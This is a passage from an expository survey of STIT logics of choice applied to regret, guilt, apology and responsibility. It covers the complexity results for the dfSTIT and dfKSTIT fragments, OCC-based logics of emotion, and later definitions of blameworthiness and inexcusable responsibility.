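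With two or more agents, the problem is PSPACE-complete. The algorithm is a tableau, a systematic attempt to build a model by breaking the formula into parts. It treats see-to-it formulas as atomic sentences and handles knowledge in the usual way. For example, if the formula requires that agent 1 does not know p, the algorithm adds a situation in which p is false and which agent 1 cannot distinguish from the actual one. For each situation, it also guesses a STIT model of polynomial size that makes the required see-to-it formulas true. It can explore the situations one branch at a time and reuse memory, so it needs only polynomial memory.

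The problem is no easier than this, because dfKSTIT contains the ordinary logic of knowledge for several agents, which is already PSPACE-hard. Adding the fragment's statements about choice to that logic therefore does not raise its complexity class.

The tableau algorithm can guess a new STIT model for each situation because the 2009 definition does not connect knowledge with choice. For example, a player who has chosen rock need not know it. Herzig and Lorini discuss a principle that would rule this out, [i]φ → K_i φ, by which agents know whatever their own choice guarantees. Under that principle, the situations that agent i cannot tell apart must all lie within one choice of i in the same STIT model. The algorithm could then no longer guess them separately, so the proof would have to change.

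In 2009 Lorini and Schwarzentruber did not know whether dfSTIT had a finite axiomatization. In their 2011 article Lorini and Schwarzentruber showed that it does, and that the version with knowledge does too. Some standard axioms cannot appear in such a system in their usual form, because formulas such as [J]φ → [J][J]φ lie outside the fragment. Other laws of STIT fit without change. One from Herzig and Lorini's list, for groups J and I with no common member, is

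(⟨∅⟩[J]χ1 ∧ ⟨∅⟩[I]χ2) → ⟨∅⟩[J ∪ I](χ1 ∧ χ2)

In words, if each group can guarantee something, the two together can guarantee both.

### More agents and more negation

The NP result assumes a fixed number of agents, so that only the length of the formula varies. If a formula can mention any number of agents, small models are harder to find, because n agents with two choices each produce 2^n outcomes. Schwarzentruber and Semmling report that satisfiability for dfSTIT is then NP-hard and co-NP-hard, and that it lies in NEXPTIME. (A problem is in co-NP if its "no" answers have short proofs.) If NP and co-NP differ, as most computer scientists believe, the problem is no longer in NP.

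Schwarzentruber and Semmling also changed where negation can occur. In dfSTIT, one can negate top-layer formulas but not middle-layer ones, so ⟨∅⟩¬[1]p is not allowed. Their new fragment, dfSTIT2, has the opposite rule, and boolSTIT allows negation in both layers.

| Language | Fixed number of agents | Any number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| **dfSTIT** | NP-complete | NP-hard and co-NP-hard, in NEXPTIME |
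| **dfSTIT2** | NP-complete | NP-hard and co-NP-hard, in Σ3 |
| **boolSTIT** | undecidable from three agents | undecidable |

Σ3 is a complexity class between NP and PSPACE. A Σ3 problem is to decide whether there is an x such that, for every y, some z passes a quick check. For boolSTIT, the paper gives the threshold as "more than 3 agents", but it describes the 2008 theorem in almost the same words, and that theorem also covers three agents.

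The difference matters for warnings about future regret, such as "In some possible outcome, agent i could have prevented χ", which is written ⟨∅⟩([AGT]χ ∧ ¬[AGT \ {i}]χ). This formula belongs to dfSTIT2 but not to dfSTIT, because it has a negated see-to-it formula inside ⟨∅⟩. Reassuring the agent that there is no such outcome requires negating the whole formula. The result contains both kinds of negation and therefore needs boolSTIT, which is undecidable even though its formulas never nest operators more than two deep.

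For the NP-complete fragments, Schwarzentruber and Semmling suggest using SAT solvers, programs that test whether propositional formulas are satisfiable. The best solvers can handle very large formulas in practice, although no known method is fast in every case.

### Emotions that depend on another agent's choice

The ban on nesting excludes many ordinary thoughts about other people's feelings. "She knows that he regrets it" is K_1 REGRET_2 χ, which belongs to dfKSTIT. But "She could have prevented his regret" is CHP_1 REGRET_2 χ, which the grammar does not allow because it puts his regret, and with it the operator K_2, inside [AGT \ {1}]. For the same reason, the fragment cannot express that she regrets his disappointment, or that she can make sure he will have no regrets.

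This is a serious loss for the conversational agents Lorini and Schwarzentruber had in mind. A program limited to dfKSTIT could represent a user's regret but could not determine whether a different choice by the program would have prevented it.

The program could still answer that question for a particular game. Suppose player 1 plays rock, player 2 plays scissors, and both see the result. Player 2 regrets not having won, since paper would have beaten rock. If player 1 had played paper, player 2 would have won and had no such regret. Player 1 could therefore have prevented player 2's regret, and a program with the table of outcomes can compute this directly. But the decidability result gives no general method for deciding whether such a formula is true in some game.

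Introducing an atomic sentence r for "player 2 regrets χ" does not avoid the restriction. The fragment includes CHP_1 r, but it cannot express the requirement that r match the definition of regret in every possible outcome, because [∅](r ↔ REGRET_2 χ) also puts knowledge inside a choice operator.

### Restricting something other than nesting

One can also limit which groups the formulas mention. Herzig and Schwarzentruber found that if the groups form a chain, each containing the one before, satisfiability is NP-complete however deeply the operators are nested. This would suit a program that tracks what agent 1 alone, out of three agents, could have prevented, since it needs only the groups ∅, {2, 3} and AGT. To track agent 2 as well, the program also needs {1, 3}, and the groups no longer form a chain. To track all three agents, it needs exactly the groups used in the undecidability proof.

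According to results from 2012, the problem for chains of groups becomes PSPACE-complete if the number of agents can vary. If formulas can mention only individuals and the group of all agents, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete.

Another option is to limit how many choices each agent has. In *The Ceteris Paribus Structure of Logics of Game Forms*, Grossi, Lorini and Schwarzentruber (2015) translate group STIT with such a limit into a decidable logic of statements about what holds "other things being equal". The limit helps because, with determinism, n agents with at most k choices each have at most k^n outcomes, so a program could in principle try every model. But some formulas may be satisfiable only in games with more choices than the limit allows.

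Adding time makes the problem harder even without groups. In *Concurrent Game Structures for Temporal STIT Logic*, Boudou and Lorini (2018) proved decidability for individual agents with the operators "next" and "until". The problem is complete for 2EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in doubly exponential time. *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (2025) proves decidability for a logic that also covers obligations, and gives an upper bound of doubly exponential memory, which the paper calls very rough.

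In 2022 Herzig, Lorini and Perrotin, in *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Seeing-to-it-that*, turned from satisfiability to model checking, the problem of deciding whether a formula is true in a given model. Standard STIT models with time are usually infinite, so the paper describes a situation more compactly by listing which atomic sentences each agent controls and which ones it is trying to change. An atomic sentence's truth value flips at the next step if some agent both controls it and is trying to change it. Checking formulas about facts, time and group choices in such a model is PSPACE-complete, however deeply the operators are nested. But the language has no knowledge operators, so it cannot express regret as Lorini and Schwarzentruber define it.

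## Guilt, responsibility and the use made of the logic since

Guilt, unlike regret, depends on what an agent thinks is right rather than what the agent wants. In 2009 Lorini and Schwarzentruber left guilt and shame to future work, citing the psychologist Richard Lazarus. According to Lazarus, a guilty person is convinced of having harmed someone or broken a norm, and believes that this was avoidable. CHP already expresses the belief that it was avoidable. A few months earlier, *Coping with shame and sense of guilt* (Turrini, Meyer and Castelfranchi, 2009) had separately used dynamic logic to describe what triggers guilt and shame and how people react to them.

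### Regret about goals, guilt about ideals

In *The face of emotions* (2011), Guiraud, Longin and colleagues define regret and guilt side by side. Lorini is one of the five authors. Their logic has an operator for each of three attitudes. Bel_i χ means that agent i believes χ, Goal_i χ that i wants χ to be true, and Ideal_i χ that i thinks it ought to promote χ. An ideal can be a social norm that someone has made their own, as when a person who identifies as an Italian citizen feels bound to pay taxes in Italy. A fourth operator, Cd_i χ, means that i could have ensured χ, given what the others did. The definitions are:

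Resp_i χ = χ ∧ Cd_i ¬χ

Regret_i χ = Goal_i ¬χ ∧ Bel_i Resp_i χ

Guilt_i χ = Ideal_i ¬χ ∧ Bel_i Resp_i χ

Resp_i χ, "i is responsible for χ", has the same reading as CHP_i χ, namely that χ is true and i could have prevented it. A driver who is fined for parking illegally regrets the fine because they did not want it and believe they could have parked elsewhere. Someone who accidentally shoots a person dead feels guilty because they hold that one must not kill and believe they could have avoided it. The definitions of regret and guilt do not include intention.

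Varying the attitude and the person responsible gives eight emotions:

| Agent i's attitude to χ | i believes that i is responsible | i believes that j is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| **i wants χ** | rejoicing | gratitude |
| **i wants ¬χ** | regret | disappointment |
| **χ is ideal for i** | moral satisfaction | admiration |
| **¬χ is ideal for i** | guilt | reproach |

Suppose agent 1 knows that the plant died because both agents watered it. If agent 1 wanted the plant to live but has no moral view about it, agent 1 feels regret without guilt. If agent 1 wanted the plant dead but thinks people ought to keep plants in their care alive, agent 1 rejoices over the death and feels guilty about it. Both cases are consistent because no axiom connects goals with ideals. In the second case, agent 1 also reproaches agent 2, who could have prevented the death too.

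The new definition of regret solves two problems with the old one. Because it uses belief, it covers the driver in a traffic jam who wrongly thinks the other road was clear. Under the old definition, the manager who had to close one of two factories both regretted closing the northern one and rejoiced over it. In this logic an agent can want something it believes impossible, but it cannot want both χ and ¬χ, so the manager, who wanted to close neither factory, only regrets the closure.

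The lottery problem remains, since an agent can still regret not buying a ticket that would have lost. The formula for guilt has the same structure, but its result is less clearly wrong. Suppose a rescue needed two people and neither tried. Under the formula, someone whose only ideal outcome was the rescue feels guilty for not trying, as many people would, even though one person's attempt would have failed.

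Cd_i can apply to any formula, including one about another agent's emotions. The logic can therefore express "agent 1 could have prevented agent 2's regret", which dfKSTIT cannot. But it drops some of STIT's assumptions about choice. Each agent has its own relation between outcomes, and no axiom connects the relations of different agents. A model may therefore contain an outcome where agent 1 chose differently and one where agent 2 did, but none where both did. STIT assumes that agents' choices are independent, which rules out such models, and the undecidability proof depends on this assumption. Guiraud and colleagues prove that their axioms are complete but do not say whether satisfiability is decidable.

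### Apologizing, thanking and reproaching

These definitions are meant to describe conversation. The philosopher John Searle sorted the things people do by speaking into five classes, one of which, the expressives, includes thanking, congratulating and apologizing. Guiraud and colleagues treat an expressive as the public expression of an emotion, and write Exp_{i,j,H} χ for "i expresses χ to j in front of the group H". Thanking someone then means expressing gratitude to them, and reproaching someone means expressing reproach.

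An apology has a more complicated definition:

Apologizes_{i,j,H} χ = Exp_{i,j,H} Sadness_i (Goal_j ¬χ ∧ χ) ∧ Exp_{i,j,H} Bel_i Resp_i χ

Being sad about something means believing that it is true while wanting it to be false. When agent i apologizes to agent j for χ, i expresses sadness that χ is true although j did not want it, and the belief that i could have prevented χ. Anyone who apologizes therefore expresses regret that the other person did not get what they wanted.

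The definition of an apology does not mention ideals, so someone who satisfies it does not necessarily express guilt. It works well for a dentist who apologizes for a painful but necessary treatment. But someone who broke a promise could also satisfy it without conceding that breaking the promise was wrong, and the person they let down might reasonably not count that as an apology.

Expressing something does not imply believing it, so insincere apologies count too. Each audience H has its own operator, which allows for private remarks. Bill can tell Mary in secret that he loves Ann and deny it to her when Bob is listening, without making his expressions to Mary inconsistent.

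Some of the definitions are too broad, including that of gratitude. When player 1 wins at rock-paper-scissors, player 2 could have prevented it by playing something else. Player 1 wanted to win and knows that player 2 could have prevented it, so by the definition player 1 is grateful to player 2, and saying so would count as thanking. The formula here describes something closer to elation, as defined earlier. Gratitude normally requires that the other person meant to help, or at least did not try to stop you.

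The logic also gives protest and reproach equivalent formulas, which the paper does not mention. A protest expresses disapproval of χ and the belief that the hearer is responsible for χ. A reproach expresses that ¬χ is ideal and that the hearer is responsible for χ. The protest adds only the belief that χ is true, which already follows from the belief that someone is responsible for χ.

Guiraud and colleagues report no implementation and no user study that could test whether people agree with such definitions, although they wrote the paper as part of a French research project on complex emotions in communication.

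### Expectation, intensity and coping

Most computer scientists who build emotional agents start from a different theory, called OCC after the psychologists Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins, who published it in 1988. It divides emotions into reactions to events, to people's actions and to objects. *A logical formalization of the OCC theory of emotions* (Adam, Herzig and Longin, 2009) translates all 22 of the theory's emotions except love and hate into a logic of belief, desire, action and time.

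Their logic covers many emotions that Lorini and Schwarzentruber's does not, including hope, fear, relief and being happy for someone else. In one of their examples, you and a friend apply for the same job, and your friend gets it by exaggerating on their CV. OCC theory predicts that you may be disappointed, happy for your friend and reproachful all at once. One can use the logic to check whether those three emotions are consistent with one another.

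Unlike Lorini and Schwarzentruber's formula for disappointment, the OCC definition concerns an event that the person had expected, and it does not require that anyone could have prevented the outcome. It therefore avoids both of the formula's departures from the everyday emotion.

Guiraud and colleagues point out that OCC theory leaves out both regret and guilt. The emotion it includes that is closest to regret is remorse, which arises when people disapprove of their own action and dislike its consequences. Remorse in this sense does not involve asking whether another action would have turned out better.

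Neither Adam and colleagues nor Lorini and Schwarzentruber model the intensity of emotions. Bas Steunebrink, Mehdi Dastani and John-Jules Meyer included it in their logical model of OCC emotions, along with coping, which is what an agent does to reduce a negative emotion. In *A logic of emotions* (2012), Dastani and Lorini object that this model assigns each emotion an intensity without explaining where the intensity comes from, and that Steunebrink and colleagues give neither a decidability result nor a complete axiomatization.

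Dastani and Lorini instead calculate the intensity from the strength of a belief and the strength of a goal. They leave the choice of function open but suggest the average or the product. For example, on a scale from 0 to 10, suppose a robot believes with strength 4 that its plan will fail and wants to avoid failure with strength 6. If intensity is the average, its fear has intensity 5. If the robot becomes certain of failure, the belief's strength rises to 10 and the fear becomes distress of intensity 8.

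The choice of function matters for unlikely disasters. If the belief has strength 1 and the goal strength 10, their average is 5.5 out of 10, while their product is 10 out of 100.

An emotion triggers coping when its intensity exceeds a certain threshold. In the paper's example, a robot intends to carry a heavy container, which needs a full battery, and then discovers that its battery is only half full. It is distressed because it is certain that the plan will fail. It also believes that it could deliver a lighter container with half a charge. This gives it what the paper calls control, meaning that some action available to it would prevent the bad result. The robot therefore reconsiders its intention. Without control, it would either believe less strongly that the plan will fail, which the paper calls wishful thinking, or come to care less about the failure. People cope in these two ways,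 but both would be poor strategies to build into a robot that has to deliver containers.

Control resembles CHP but concerns what the agent can still prevent. The logic has a single agent, and the emotions it covers concern the results of actions the agent still intends to perform. It is decidable, but it cannot express regret, guilt or reproach.

EMA, by Jonathan Gratch and Stacy Marsella, is the model with a working implementation. It is quantitative, models the intensity of emotions, and predicts what people will feel and how they will cope. Dastani and Lorini find it hard to compare with the logics because Gratch and Marsella do not describe an underlying logic. Experiments cited by Adam and colleagues give a reason to want such systems, because machines that expressed emotions increased people's enjoyment and improved their performance. But those experiments predate Lorini and Schwarzentruber's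 logic, so they are not evidence that its definitions help.

### What people knew when they chose

Later work has mostly reused the formula for "could have prevented" without the emotions. Logicians who study responsibility wrote much of this work, which consists of definitions, theorems and algorithms rather than working systems. Lorini, Longin and Mayor's *A logical analysis of responsibility attribution* (2014) connects responsibility to emotion by analysing how guilt, pride, moral approval and moral disapproval depend on whom an agent holds responsible. It then covers collective responsibility and collective guilt.

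The collective part covers a case that the earlier definitions miss. If three voters unanimously elect a candidate and later all think this was wrong, none of them feels guilty by the 2011 definition, because none could have prevented it alone. The logic of Guiraud and colleagues has no operator for what a group could have prevented, but STIT, which the 2014 article uses, has one.

The article also distinguishes what agents know before they choose, after they choose but before they learn the others' choices, and after all the choices are public. Game theorists call these ex ante, ex interim and ex post knowledge. The distinction matters because what someone knew at the time affects how much we blame them.

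Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019), in *Stit Semantics for Epistemic Notions Based on Information Disclosure in Interactive Settings*, illustrate this with a story about a bomb squad. Luther and Benji must each cut a wire on one of two linked bombs, but the right wires depend on which detonators their colleague Ethan has secured. They have lost contact with him, so both cut the red wire, which is the best guess, and Luther's bomb explodes. In a second version, Luther secretly works for the terrorists and has found out what Ethan did, so he cuts the red wire to set off the bomb.

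In both versions Luther could have prevented the explosion by cutting the green wire, so CHP does not distinguish them. In the second version, but not the first, Luther knows when he chooses that cutting the red wire will set off his bomb. The explosion also destroys the evidence of which bomb went off, so in the first version Luther never learns that his choice caused it. He does not believe he was responsible, so he does not feel guilty by the 2011 definition.

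Ramírez Abarca and Broersen criticize the 2014 logic for assuming that agents always know which action they have chosen. Suppose Ethan cannot tell the two detonators apart and disables one of them. He does not know which one he has disabled, but the 2014 logic does not allow for this, so no agent in it can offer the excuse that they did not know what they were doing.

They also find that in the 2014 logic, an agent that didn't know when it chose that it was bringing something about cannot learn this afterwards. This excludes a common source of guilt, discovering that one's own action made an accident inevitable. An agent can still discover that it could have prevented something, because that depends on what the other agents chose.

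*Action theories* and most of the other STIT literature leave out both intentions and emotions. *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (2023) adds them in a richer STIT logic that distinguishes causal, informational and motivational responsibility. Luther's responsibility is only causal in the first version of the story, but in the second he also knows what he is doing and intends it.

### Blame and excuses

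Because CHP is a judgement made with hindsight, it is a weak basis for blame. Pavel Naumov and Jia Tao use a stricter condition, under which a group is blameworthy for χ if χ is true and the group had a strategy to prevent it and knew beforehand what that strategy was. *Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (2018) credits Lorini and Schwarzentruber with observing that STIT can express a variation of its definition. *An epistemic logic of blameworthiness* (2020) also cites their 2011 article.

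Apart from the condition about knowledge, this is χ ∧ ⟨∅⟩[J]¬χ in STIT notation, meaning that χ is true but the group could have guaranteed ¬χ. When both agents water the plant and it dies, neither is blameworthy by this standard, although each could have prevented the death.

Naumov and Tao (2023), in *Counterfactual and Seeing-to-it Responsibilities in Strategic Games*, compare responsibility for an outcome the agent could have prevented (counterfactual responsibility) with responsibility for an outcome the agent saw to (seeing-to-it responsibility). They prove that counterfactual responsibility can be defined in terms of seeing-to-it responsibility, but not the other way round. Lorini and Schwarzentruber likewise define CHP, their "could have prevented" operator, in terms of seeing to it.

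Requiring a guarantee excuses too many people. Suppose a driver without a seat belt is injured in a crash, and a belt would have prevented the injury. The driver had no strategy that guaranteed safety, since some crashes injure people who wear belts, but not wearing one was still a bad choice.

De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf*, offer a condition that covers this case. They identify what they call passive responsibility with Lorini and Schwarzentruber's CHP, and define a stricter kind, inexcusable responsibility. An agent is inexcusably responsible for χ if it could have prevented χ by a strategy that dominates the one it chose. One strategy dominates another if it avoids χ in every situation in which the other does. If a belt never makes an injury worse, wearing one dominates not wearing one, so the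 driver has no excuse.

This condition is between the other two in strength. A strategy that guarantees ¬χ dominates every other strategy, so anyone who had one and let χ happen has no excuse. Anyone without an excuse could have prevented χ. In the original plant example, both agents have an excuse, because watering is better if the other agent does nothing and worse if the other agent waters. In a similar example in the 2024 paper, a robot looks after a plant and it may rain. If extra water does no harm, watering dominates waiting for rain, so a robot that lets the plant dry out has no excuse.

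The paper also replaces single choices with strategies that unfold over time. To decide whether the robot could have prevented the plant's death, one holds the environment's strategy fixed, including how it would have reacted to a different action. This changes the verdict on the foreman who could have told a worker to stop. If the worker's strategy was to stop when told, the foreman could have prevented what happened.

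The drawback is that nobody can observe a whole strategy. If the foreman said nothing, the record does not show whether the worker would have obeyed. Given only the record of events, De Giacomo and colleagues therefore hold an agent responsible if at least one strategy of the environment that fits the record would make the agent responsible. This is a low standard of proof, because that strategy may be very unlikely.

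Before acting, an agent can also use the definitions to check whether a plan might leave it responsible for a bad outcome. It can avoid being responsible without an excuse by choosing a strategy that no other strategy strictly dominates. Such a strategy always exists, but finding one is 2EXPTIME-complete.
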